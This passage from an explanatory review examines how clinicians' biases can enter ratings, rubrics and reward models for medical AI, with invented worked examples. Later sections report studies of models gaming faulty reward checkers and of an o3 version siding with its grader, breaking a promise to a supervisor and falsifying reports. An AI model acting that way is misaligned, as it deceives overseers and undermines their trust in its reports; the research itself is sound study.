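By contrast, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, argue that errors arise in both kinds of thinking because physicians lack access to the right knowledge. Mamede and Schmidt take a less sweeping position, treating availability bias as real in their experiments but arguing that it mainly misleads physicians who know too little about what separates similar-looking diseases. Al Essa and colleagues also suggest that missing knowledge makes people susceptible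 to misleading details. In the breathless patient, for example, heart failure tends to make both legs swell, whereas a clot in a leg vein usually affects one. A physician who knows this well has a reason to question heart failure when only one leg is swollen.

If clinicians make errors because of how they reason, learning about biases should help them with many diseases. If they make errors because they lack knowledge, learning about particular diseases should help with those diseases, and a general warning about bias should do little.

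*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) measured this kind of knowledge in 62 residents. After a diagnostic exercise like the earlier ones, residents had two seconds to decide whether a finding belonged to a disease. The researchers divided them into two groups by their accuracy on findings that separate similar diseases. Across four cases resembling a recent one, the less knowledgeable residents gave the recent diagnosis an average of 0.97 times, and the more knowledgeable residents 0.35 times. The groups did not differ significantly on the other cases.

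Both groups had similar clinical experience. They also spent about the same time on each case, so the more knowledgeable residents were not thinking for longer. But the recent case had no significant effect when all residents were analysed together, and its effect in the less knowledgeable group was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The residents also differed in knowledge before the study began, so something else associated with knowledge could have protected the more knowledgeable group.

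### The "immunisation" trial

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) addressed that last problem in a randomised trial, *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*. They assigned 91 second-year residents from eight Brazilian teaching hospitals to study either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice. The residents diagnosed practice cases, made tables of the findings that supported or weakened each possible diagnosis, and compared them with tables completed by experts.

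A week later, the researchers exposed each resident to an example of either inflammatory bowel disease, which causes diarrhoea, or viral hepatitis, which causes jaundice. All the residents then diagnosed three cases that resembled each disease but had other causes. Each resident therefore had relevant training for only some of the cases, and had recently seen a misleading example for only some of them.

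| Mean accuracy (0 to 1) | Trained on these diseases | Not trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| After a misleading recent example | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Without one | 0.36 | 0.41 |

When residents had seen a misleading example, relevant training raised their accuracy by 0.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27). The example significantly lowered accuracy only when residents lacked that training. This is the best evidence for Mamede and Schmidt's account, because residents were randomly assigned what to learn.

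The bottom row is hard to explain by missing knowledge alone. Without a misleading example, training made no significant difference, although a lack of knowledge should have hurt the untrained residents there too. The simplest reading is that the recent example caused additional errors and that knowing the distinguishing features prevented them. Each of those errors would then involve both faulty reasoning and missing knowledge.

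The trial also does not fully settle which remedy to choose, because comparing diagnoses finding by finding gives practice in reasoning as well as teaching facts, and no group received training about biases instead. The benefit may not extend to other symptoms, so preparing a rater for every kind of case could take a lot of teaching. Even with training, the residents' average accuracy was only 0.40.

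### Whether bias training reduces errors

Reviews of debiasing find modest benefits at best. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and found a small but significant improvement. However, the participants were students in general, and resisting a bias in a classroom exercise is different from diagnosing a patient correctly. In medicine, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022) estimated from 26 studies that cognitive reasoning tools can improve diagnostic accuracy slightly.

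Much of the medical evidence is weak. Prakash and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of ways to improve diagnostic decisions. Monash Health (2020), an Australian health service, notes that the results were "clear and likely to be true" in only five of them. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* covers 13 studies. Five concerned cognitive bias, and only one of the 13 was a randomised trial.

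The reviews also combine very different methods. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, describes a 2016 review in which clinicians were consistently helped by guided reflection and by cognitive forcing, a technique that makes them stop and consider alternatives. But Staal and colleagues cite trials in which cognitive forcing training, a general debiasing checklist and a tool for slowing down all failed to improve accuracy. The teaching guide *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites an experiment, not fully randomised, in which final-year students did better after learning about biases.

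Methods that direct attention to the diseases themselves have a better record. Researchers compared a checklist of general questions about biased thinking with a list of possible diagnoses for the case, and only the list of diagnoses significantly improved accuracy. Structured reflection is similar because clinicians compare diagnoses with the findings and don't have to name a bias. Its benefit also depends on what they know. In one experiment, careful analysis helped residents with complex cases but helped students only with simple ones.

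Telling clinicians to slow down is unlikely to help much. In the experiment by Staal and colleagues, residents averaged 115 seconds to reach a correct diagnosis and 129 seconds to reach a wrong one. Harder cases may explain some of the difference, but the residents would have had trouble choosing where to slow down, because their average confidence was almost unrelated to their average accuracy. A developer who wants better labels would probably gain more from choosing raters who know the relevant look-alike diseases than from giving a general lecture on bias. However, none of these studies tested raters of model answers.

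### Whether experts can pick out biased labels

Another possible safeguard, having experts read each rater's reasoning and discard the labels that show bias, would probably not work. Zwaan and colleagues found near-zero agreement among physicians looking for biases in written cases, even though the physicians, whom they had recruited from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, were not new to the subject. With agreement that low, whether a label survived would depend mostly on which expert read it.

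Telling the experts how the case turned out would make matters worse. The physicians reported about twice as many biases when the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis, so experts who knew the outcome would tend to discard labels that had turned out wrong and keep those that had turned out right, even if the reasoning was equally good. The developer could filter the labels this way more easily by checking the outcomes directly.

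The cases in this experiment were deliberately ambiguous, and experts might agree more about blatant errors or with stricter definitions. For example, Crowley and colleagues used software that applied its rules consistently to pathologists' recorded steps. But the software needed a record of each finding and hypothesis as the pathologist entered it, and a preference label does not contain that record.

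Even a perfect reviewer would miss some biased labels, because clinicians make the same mistakes for other reasons. In the Wikipedia experiment, residents who had not read about a disease wrongly diagnosed it about half as often as those who had. Roughly half of these mistakes among the residents who had read about it would therefore probably have happened anyway. Comparing the two groups shows how many errors the reading added, but an individual wrong diagnosis looks the same whether or not the reading caused it.

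## How these errors enter ratings, written answers and rubrics

The physicians in these experiments were diagnosing cases, not rating answers. Mahajan, Obermeyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cognitive bias in clinical large language models* that medical experts can transfer the same kinds of cognitive biases to AI systems through training data and validation, and that training labels can encode confirmation bias by reinforcing what clinicians already assume. Their article is a commentary with no new data. Some of its examples show language models making errors that resemble clinicians' biases, such as GPT-4 sticking with its own wrong first diagnosis, but a model could also learn such errors from its training text rather than from clinicians' labels. Researchers did not trace a model's error back to a biased label in any of the examples.

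Suppose a rater is given a case text and two model answers. The text begins with "known heart failure, short of breath since yesterday" and only later mentions a racing heart and an operation two weeks ago. Answer A recommends a diuretic, explains how a weak heart lets fluid collect in the lungs, and advises daily weighing. Answer B gives the same advice and adds a test for a clot.

### What the rater cannot do

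An emergency physician who settles on heart failure too early may still find a missed clot after examining the patient's legs, ordering a scan, or noticing an hour later that the diuretic hasn't helped. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, point out that physicians develop their competence during residency by directly observing what treatments do to patients. A rater has only the text and usually moves on to the next item without learning what happened, so they can overlook a clot in fifty items without being corrected.

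Unlike a clinician in an emergency, a rater has no patient waiting and may have time to look things up, but can't look up a fact about the patient that the case leaves out. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that the odds of physicians disagreeing about an answer doubled when a case contained uncertainty that more information could have resolved, although this explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. Disagreement at least shows the developer that there may be a problem. If the text doesn't mention the patient's legs and every rater assumes that both are swollen, as is usual in heart failure, the raters will agree and the developer will have no warning.

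### Reading the case

The item mentions heart failure in its first few words and the operation only later. The study of veterans' triage notes and the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues suggest that a rater could already have heart failure in mind when they reach the operation, and give the operation too little weight. This is an inference, because both studies looked at how people make diagnoses, not how they rate answers.

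If the effect occurs in raters, it may be more uniform than in a hospital. In a hospital, nurses describe similar patients differently, and most of the veterans' notes did not mention heart failure. Raters judging the same item all read the same words in the same order, so a misleading opening would push them towards the same diagnosis.

### Reading the model's answer

The rater may read answer A before forming a view of the case. The answer is fluent and what it says is medically sound, so it is easy to accept. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. Researchers have measured it in clinicians many times, but mostly in those using AI for advice.

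*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using and checking AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73.3 per cent on a score for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with unaltered recommendations. These averages cover all six cases, so the drop on the three altered cases was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, whereas a clinician rating a model's answer has to read it.

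Both groups in the trial had AI help, so the result doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it is, since wrong AI advice reduced their accuracy below baseline.

Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The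 researchers simulated the AI system, so these results measure how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI.

In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the recommendations did not eliminate the effect.

Physicians can still adopt a model's wrong answer after recording a correct one of their own. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered each question before seeing a model's answer and the sources it cited. They then judged whether each source supported the model's answer, which brings the task closer to a rater's, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. However, in the 48 decisions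 where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31. Physicians kept it in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no source supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The study did not randomly assign which wrong answers looked well supported, so harder questions may explain part of this difference.

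A model's advice may make each physician more accurate but do little for the accuracy of a panel's majority vote. If five physicians were each right 70.8 per cent of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be right on about 85 per cent of questions. If advice raised each physician's accuracy to 82.6 per cent but they all erred on the same questions, the majority would be right on only 82.6 per cent. Both assumptions are extreme, since unaided physicians share some errors and advised physicians don't share all of theirs. But advice can still make physicians' errors more alike, so that a majority vote removes fewer of them.

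The harm from adopting an AI's wrong suggestions can also be small. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI assistance. In 477 of them, a diagnosis that had been wrong without AI became correct, and only 12 (0.2 per cent) met the strict definition of this harm. That percentage is a share of all readings, including those in which the AI made no error. Raters who judge an unfinished model's answers may encounter errors more often.

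Raters also know that their job is to find fault, which may make them more alert than a clinician seeking advice. A randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task is closer to rating in this respect, although it did not concern medical raters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

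### Earlier items, time pressure and the final diagnosis

Order effects are among the few measured influences on clinicians' ratings, although the clinicians studied were rating trainee doctors, not model answers. In an online experiment reported by Yeates, 61 clinicians watched the same videos of good, borderline and poor performances by first-year doctors in different orders. They rated a good performance higher when it followed a poor one, and a single preceding video was enough to affect ratings. Yeates, Moreau and Eva (2015), in *Are Examiners' Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, found a smaller effect in real clinical examinations, and it persisted after examiners had judged several candidates.

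A rater might score the same answer higher after a series of dangerous answers than after excellent ones. Recent items could also cause availability bias. Both effects are systematic if all raters see the items in the same order, but they mostly become random error if each rater gets a different random order.

Time pressure may make the model's answer more influential. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each session had a time limit. The AI's estimate influenced the final figure almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Giving an independent estimate equal weight is generally rational, so this influence is not necessarily a bias. Experts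 also abandoned initially correct judgments after seeing wrong AI estimates, at a rate of about 7 per cent, which is better evidence of bias. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. OpenAI's accounts do not show whether its physicians rate answers under similar pressure.

A developer may also tell the rater how the case ended. This would stop the rater from overlooking a clot the patient had, but it could distort their judgment of what was reasonable beforehand. Suppose 100 patients match the description in the item and 15 of them have a clot. At that risk, a clinician might reasonably test all 100. A rater who judged only by the outcome would prefer answer B for the 15 patients with a clot and answer A for the other 85, so most of the labels would favour not testing. Zwaan and colleagues found this hindsight bias in physicians reviewing written cases, but it is an inference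 that it also affects ratings of model answers.

### Choosing between two answers

These influences may conflict when the rater chooses between A and B. A rater anchored on heart failure may consider the clot test unnecessary and prefer A. But B mentions a clot, which could prompt the rater to go back to the operation in the case text. Comparing answers therefore offers some protection if one of them contains what the rater missed. If neither mentions a clot, the rater still has to label one as preferred, and will choose whichever is better in other respects.

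Reading A could also strengthen a mistaken view. Mahajan and colleagues cite an experiment in which pathology experts were more likely to keep a wrong estimate if an AI recommendation agreed with it. A rater who already believes that heart failure explains everything may take A's clear explanation as confirmation.

Style and length can also affect ratings. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 195 questions from a public online forum, in which licensed health professionals preferred a chatbot's reply to a physician's in 78.6 per cent of evaluations. The chatbot's replies were substantially longer, so the result doesn't show how much of the preference was due to better medical content. In the running case, a preference for longer answers would favour B, which has the extra advice about a clot, and would counteract the anchoring error. The final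 label could then be right even though both biases had influenced it.

### Writing an answer, with or without a draft

A rater who writes an answer from scratch has no second answer to remind them of a diagnosis they missed, such as a clot. A developer could instead give them a model's draft to improve, and OpenAI compared the two methods for HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians who wrote without help scored lowest in tests with September 2024 models, while physicians who edited those models' answers could improve them. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's newest models scored higher than the physicians' answers. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions, so a low score may reflect unfamiliarity with the format more than weak clinical reasoning.

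These results support giving writers a draft, but the reported scores measure the overall quality of the finished answers, not whether physicians kept the drafts' mistakes.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 simulated patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each draft before sending it (PCMed Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). They sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75 per cent of the physicians considered the drafts safe, epocrates reports. All but one sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to Medical Economics. The figures don't show how many errors the same physicians would have made without drafts. Still, editing these drafts is close to what a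 rater does when correcting a model's answer, and the results suggest that a chance to edit does not ensure careful checking.

### Rubrics that omit a diagnosis

A rubric author who reads "known heart failure" and considers no other explanation might write the first four criteria in this invented rubric. The final row shows the scores if the author had thought of a clot and changed only the penalty, replacing it with a criterion worth 5 points for suggesting a test.

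| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a diuretic | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains the build-up of fluid | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Advises daily weighing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Suggests tests not needed for heart failure | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **7** |
| **Total with the clot criterion instead** | | **10** | **15** |

One criterion reverses the ranking, although the other three are medically sound. Rubrics often have few other criteria to compensate for such an omission. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus*. HealthBench Professional has 1,135 for its 525 conversations, or about two each. Authors may omit alternatives because they have already settled on a diagnosis. This is an inference from research on premature closure, and measuring it would require a record of which diagnoses each author had considered.

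Later review may not add what a rubric omits. For *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online consultations, a language model drafts criteria using the reply that a physician gave the patient. Physicians then help to revise or remove criteria that are too specific to that reply, so that other acceptable answers can score well. This review is less likely to add a diagnosis that the original physician never considered, because the draft contains no faulty criterion for a reviewer to notice.

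### How many criteria follow guidelines

Rubric authors may also draw less on their own experience than the example implies. Kaul and Khurshid examined all 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, excluding 150 that were not clinical, such as those about formatting. For each of the remaining 985, they used a language model to look for a supporting passage in a clinical guideline or similar authoritative document, then checked the results by hand. They classified 881 criteria, or 89 per cent, as supported, and lowered the figure to 86 per cent to allow for errors. Of the others, 67 had no counterpart in the document, 28 contradicted it, and 9 concerned questions described in the document as lacking evidence or consensus.

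By comparison, large studies estimate that clinicians follow guidelines only about 55 to 60 per cent of the time in practice. Kaul and Khurshid suggest that experts given an abstract grading task may defer to documents instead of conveying all their expertise. This could keep an expert's recent cases from influencing the rubric, but it could also lead experts to share a different error wherever guidelines are out of date or too simple.

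Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. One of her medicines, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, so her physician stopped it and reduced her diuretic. OpenEvidence, an AI service designed to cite authoritative documents, followed the heart failure guidelines and recommended more diuretic. A grader using a rubric based on the same guidelines might have marked the physician's successful plan as wrong.

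The gap between 86 per cent and 55 to 60 per cent is only suggestive, because the first figure is the share of written criteria for which a search found support, while the second describes the care patients received. Care can depart from a guideline because the physician doesn't know it, the patient refuses the treatment or the clinic runs out of time, and only the first of these applies to someone writing a rubric. The studies of practice also date from 2003 and 2012 and did not follow the clinicians who wrote the rubrics. A stronger test would compare the criteria clinicians write for a type of patient with how those same clinicians treat such patients.

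The analysis also covers only the criteria that authors wrote, so it cannot detect omissions. A guideline on heart failure could support all three positive criteria in the invented rubric, and the search would count each as well grounded even though the rubric never mentions a clot.

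## What training does with an error that raters share

Training on preference labels has two mathematical steps, and both treat an error that most raters share as evidence of what a good answer is. The outcome also depends on what the model had already learned and on whether any labels are free of the error.

### From labels to rewards

Developers usually fit a reward model with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score, called its reward, and assumes that a rater's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. For answers A and B to the same question,

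probability that a rater prefers B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))).

This is the logistic function. It gives 50 per cent when the rewards are equal and about 73 per cent when B's reward is one point higher. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts it until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. With many labels on one pair, the best fit is

*r*(B) − *r*(A) = ln(share of labels for B / share of labels for A).

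In practice, most pairs have only one or a few labels, so the reward model has to estimate the gap from similar pairs. The formula has no term for whether B is medically right.

Some systematic errors do no harm, because only the difference between answers' scores counts. If every rater takes three points off every answer, that difference stays the same, but it changes if raters take three points off only the answers that recommend a clot test.

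### From rewards to answers

The developer then trains the answering model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a number *β* multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. Without a penalty, training can push the model towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. The best balance between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

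starting probability × exp(reward / *β*).

A smaller *β* allows the model to move further. Direct preference optimization aims at the same balance.

Putting the two steps together gives a simple rule for a choice between two answers:

odds of B after training = starting odds × (odds of B in the labels)^(1/*β*).

If the model starts equally likely to give either answer and *β* is 1, it ends up giving each answer as often as raters preferred it. If *β* is 0.2, the rule raises the raters' odds to the fifth power, so a modest majority among raters becomes a large majority of the model's answers.

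### The heart failure note in numbers

These figures are invented for illustration. Answer A again treats only the patient's heart failure, while answer B, the better one, adds a test for a clot. On most items, raters make random errors 30 per cent of the time, so 70 per cent of labels favour B. On items that open with "known heart failure", most raters see no need for the test, so only 40 per cent of labels favour B. The model starts out equally likely to give either answer, and *β* is 0.2.

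| Items | Labels for B | Fitted reward gap, B minus A | Model gives B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the misleading opening | 70% | +0.85 | 99% |
| With the misleading opening | 40% | −0.41 | 12% |

Training almost removes the raters' random errors. The raters were right 70 per cent of the time, and the model trained on their feedback is right 99 per cent of the time. But training makes an error that the raters share more common. They chose the wrong answer, A, in 60 per cent of cases, and the model gives it in 88 per cent.

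As with averaged scores, more labels would only make the wrong result more certain. For items with the misleading opening, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reward gap runs from about −0.81 to just below zero with 100 labels, and from −0.45 to −0.37 with 10,000.

The error is also hard to see in overall figures. If one item in ten has the misleading opening, overall label accuracy falls only from 70 to 67 per cent. If random errors across all items had caused that fall, the trained model would still give the better answer about 97 per cent of the time. Because the errors are concentrated in one kind of item, the model instead gives the better answer about 90 per cent of the time, and nearly all its failures involve patients with known heart failure.

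A cruder reward model might do better here. If it could not distinguish the two kinds of item, it would fit a single reward gap to the pooled labels, 67 per cent of which favour B, and would score B higher on every item. A reward model that picks up more detail in the case can also learn the raters' error more exactly.

A random error rate of 30 per cent is plausible. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged about 39 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, as probably noisy, although some of those labels may reflect reasonable disagreement.

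The example also assumes unlimited labels and an exact optimum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same assumptions to analyse why trained models agree too readily with their users, and traces the problem to the preferences themselves rather than to a failure of reward modelling. It cautions that real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and that limited computing power keeps real training from reaching the exact optimum. Training that stops early would leave the model closer to its starting point than the table suggests.

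### Experiments with random and systematic errors

Researchers have tested parts of this account by deliberately adding errors to training data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models still performed well with 25 per cent of the labels randomly corrupted. Systematic shifts in the calibration of the ratings also made little difference, perhaps because the shifts largely cancel out when a reward model compares two answers. But Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even low levels of random noise badly degraded reward models.

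An arithmetic experiment separates the two kinds of error most clearly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes how Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, using a program that rewarded correct answers. They then introduced different faults into the program. When it made random mistakes at moderate rates, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. When it wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word, the result depended on the word.

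*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports accuracy of 85.6 per cent with a sound program, 64.3 per cent when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6 per cent when it was "python". A model can begin an answer with "Certainly" and still do the sum correctly. With "python", the models learned to write something resembling computer code, followed by a made-up result. The proportion of wrong answers that the program accepted at the start of training did not predict how much harm the program would do.

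The program could also wrongly reject correct answers, and models often found a way around this. Gupta and Joshi report that when the program rejected correct answers in English, models learned to answer in Chinese. A medical model could not get around raters who dislike unnecessary-looking tests in this way, because they mark down the correct advice itself. The easiest way to earn a higher reward would be to leave out the clot test. This is an inference from arithmetic to medicine, but omitting a test is at least as easy to learn as opening with "Certainly".

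Gupta and Joshi conclude from the whole survey that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

Researchers planted the errors in these experiments, but Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied mistakes that people had made while writing database queries to answer plain-language questions. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points lower than training on the corrected ones. An algorithm designed to compensate for wrong labels did not reliably recover the loss. Zhu and Kang point out that such algorithms assume errors occur at random across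 questions, whereas real errors depend on the question, as they do with the heart failure note.

### Wrong reference answers in MedCalc-Bench

A medical experiment made a similar comparison using MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a clinical score, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is. The benchmark has 10,053 training items and 1,047 test items, covering 55 calculators. To produce the reference answers, GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the relevant details from each note, and scripts calculated the score.

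Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked those answers in three stages. First, they had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, audit every test label and the working behind it five times. A label counted as a likely error only if at least four runs rejected it. This flagged 279 labels (26.6 per cent) across 40 of the 55 calculators. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin. In another, the script for the Glasgow Coma Scale had counted a value twice. A physician reviewed seven flagged labels and agreed that all seven were wrong.

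Gemini then calculated the scores from the notes without seeing the original labels. Its repeated runs agreed closely enough to provide a new label for 887 of the test items. For 286 items, or 27.3 per cent of the full test, the new label either differed from the original by more than 5 per cent or indicated that the score could not be calculated.

Three physicians then worked through 50 of the items on which the original and new labels disagreed most, without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the original in 10. Only one physician answered each item, and no second physician checked the answers for mistakes. The figures describe the most disputed items, not the whole test.

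Ye and colleagues also measured how the labels affected a model trained on them. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 items. For each item, the model wrote eight answers, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. One copy earned rewards for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones, which was the only difference between them. On the 887 test items, the copy trained on the new labels scored 71.4 per cent and the other 62.6 per cent, a gap of 8.7 points before rounding. Training on the new labels also gave higher scores in a search over nine combinations of training settings.

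The comparison favours the new labels in one respect, because Ye and colleagues scored both copies against test labels from the same Gemini process that had supplied one copy's rewards. If Gemini consistently misapplied a scoring rule, the copy that learned this error gained points for it. The physicians' answers suggest that the new labels are better on the whole, but those answers covered only 50 items.

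Some of the gap may also come from learning when not to answer. The new labels marked the score as impossible to calculate for 66 of the 887 test items (7.4 per cent), whereas the original labels always gave an answer. The copy trained on the original labels was therefore never rewarded for declining. This would still be an effect of the labels, but it differs from learning wrong medical facts.

The errors in the original labels came from a language model and code, not from clinicians. Some were systematic, since a faulty script can repeat its mistake in every patient with the same findings, but Ye and colleagues did not separate systematic from random errors in the training experiment. The experiment shows that replacing flawed medical reference answers can substantially change a model's measured accuracy, but it did not measure how much harm anchoring or premature closure among raters would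 do.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model could also learn to give whatever answer its grader prefers, which is a more general lesson than any single error. This is difficult to detect because the model behaves the same as one that has learned to give good answers, except when the grader is wrong.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model followed its grader's preferences over its users' by changing what it believed about both. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that preferred one style of computer code and users who preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy wrote in the style it associated with the grader, the model was following the grader's preference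 over the users'. They repeated the procedure with OpenAI's leadership, and with a fictional European law, in place of the users.

The team from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, which makes it less likely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

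The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not finish its task without it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, produced similar results.

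These were coding tasks, and the documents introduced the beliefs artificially. If the same tendency arose in medical training, a model might have learned from its training text that recent surgery raises the risk of a clot, yet still omit the test because raters tended to prefer answers without it. Teaching such a model more medicine might not correct the omission.

### When earlier knowledge could offset the error

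In the formula for the trained model, the reward multiplies the starting odds, so a model that strongly favours the right answer before preference training can still favour it after training on some bad labels. Suppose the model initially recommends the clot test in 95 per cent of cases with the misleading opening. With the same labels and the same *β* as before, it would still recommend the test in 71 per cent of those cases after training. The test would remain the more common answer only if the starting figure were above 88 per cent.

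Experiments also suggest that what a model already knows affects how well it tolerates wrong rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of reward labels corrupted. Llama models did worse at 50 per cent corruption, as did Qwen models on problems about graphs. Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model that improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Other model families gained little or got worse. The Qwen model could often reconstruct test problems from their opening words, so it may have already seen many of them, and its apparent resistance to bad rewards may partly reflect memorised answers.

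A model's earlier knowledge doesn't protect it from an error in the feedback if that knowledge contains the same error. Zhu and Kang trained a model on its own wrong answers. Its average reward was 149 per cent higher than with correct answers, because it already tended to give the answers that the faulty labels rewarded. Its accuracy on three groups of mathematics tests was 8.5 to 10 points lower than after training on correct answers. Clinicians write much of the medical text that exists, and if they tend in that text to attribute breathlessness to heart failure whenever the patient has a history of it, a model could share the raters' tendency before feedback training begins.

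### When cleaner data could offset the error

A fairly small number of correct labels can reverse the sign of the reward gap if the developer knows which items are affected. In the invented example, replacing one-sixth of the labels on those items, chosen at random, with correct ones would raise support for B from 40 to 50 per cent, and any further corrections would make B the preferred answer. If 10,000 labels in a set of 100,000 concern affected items, one-sixth is about 1,700 labels. A developer who did not know which items were affected would have to check about ten times as many for the same result.

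Gupta and Joshi's result supports such targeting, although they studied a different kind of training, which used a model's own most common answer as the reference. Checked labels for 20 per cent of the problems kept performance from collapsing when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

A developer can also use a few clean labels to estimate how often the others are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for judgments of single answers as good or bad, and allow the error rates to vary from item to item. If *μ* is the chance that a rater rejects a good answer and *ν* the chance that a rater approves a bad one, then

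share approved = (1 − *μ* − *ν*) × share truly good + *ν*.

Suppose raters approve 40 per cent of answers that recommend a clot test for patients with known heart failure. The raters may be judging correctly, with 40 per cent of the tests justified. Or every test may be justified, and the raters may be people who approve only 40 per cent of justified tests and 10 per cent of unjustified ones. The approvals alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, and Pan and colleagues note that item-specific error rates generally cannot be identified without some clean labels.

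The correction also requires *μ* and *ν* to add up to less than 1. If raters approved 40 per cent of justified tests and 40 per cent of unjustified ones, the two rates would add up to exactly 1, and the ratings would contain no information about which tests were justified.

Pan and colleagues suggest obtaining the clean labels from targeted expert audits or repeated annotation. Either could work for random errors. But if the experts who provide the "clean" labels also see no need for a clot test after reading "known heart failure", the method will calibrate the other ratings to the error they all share.

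## Whether medical language models make the same errors

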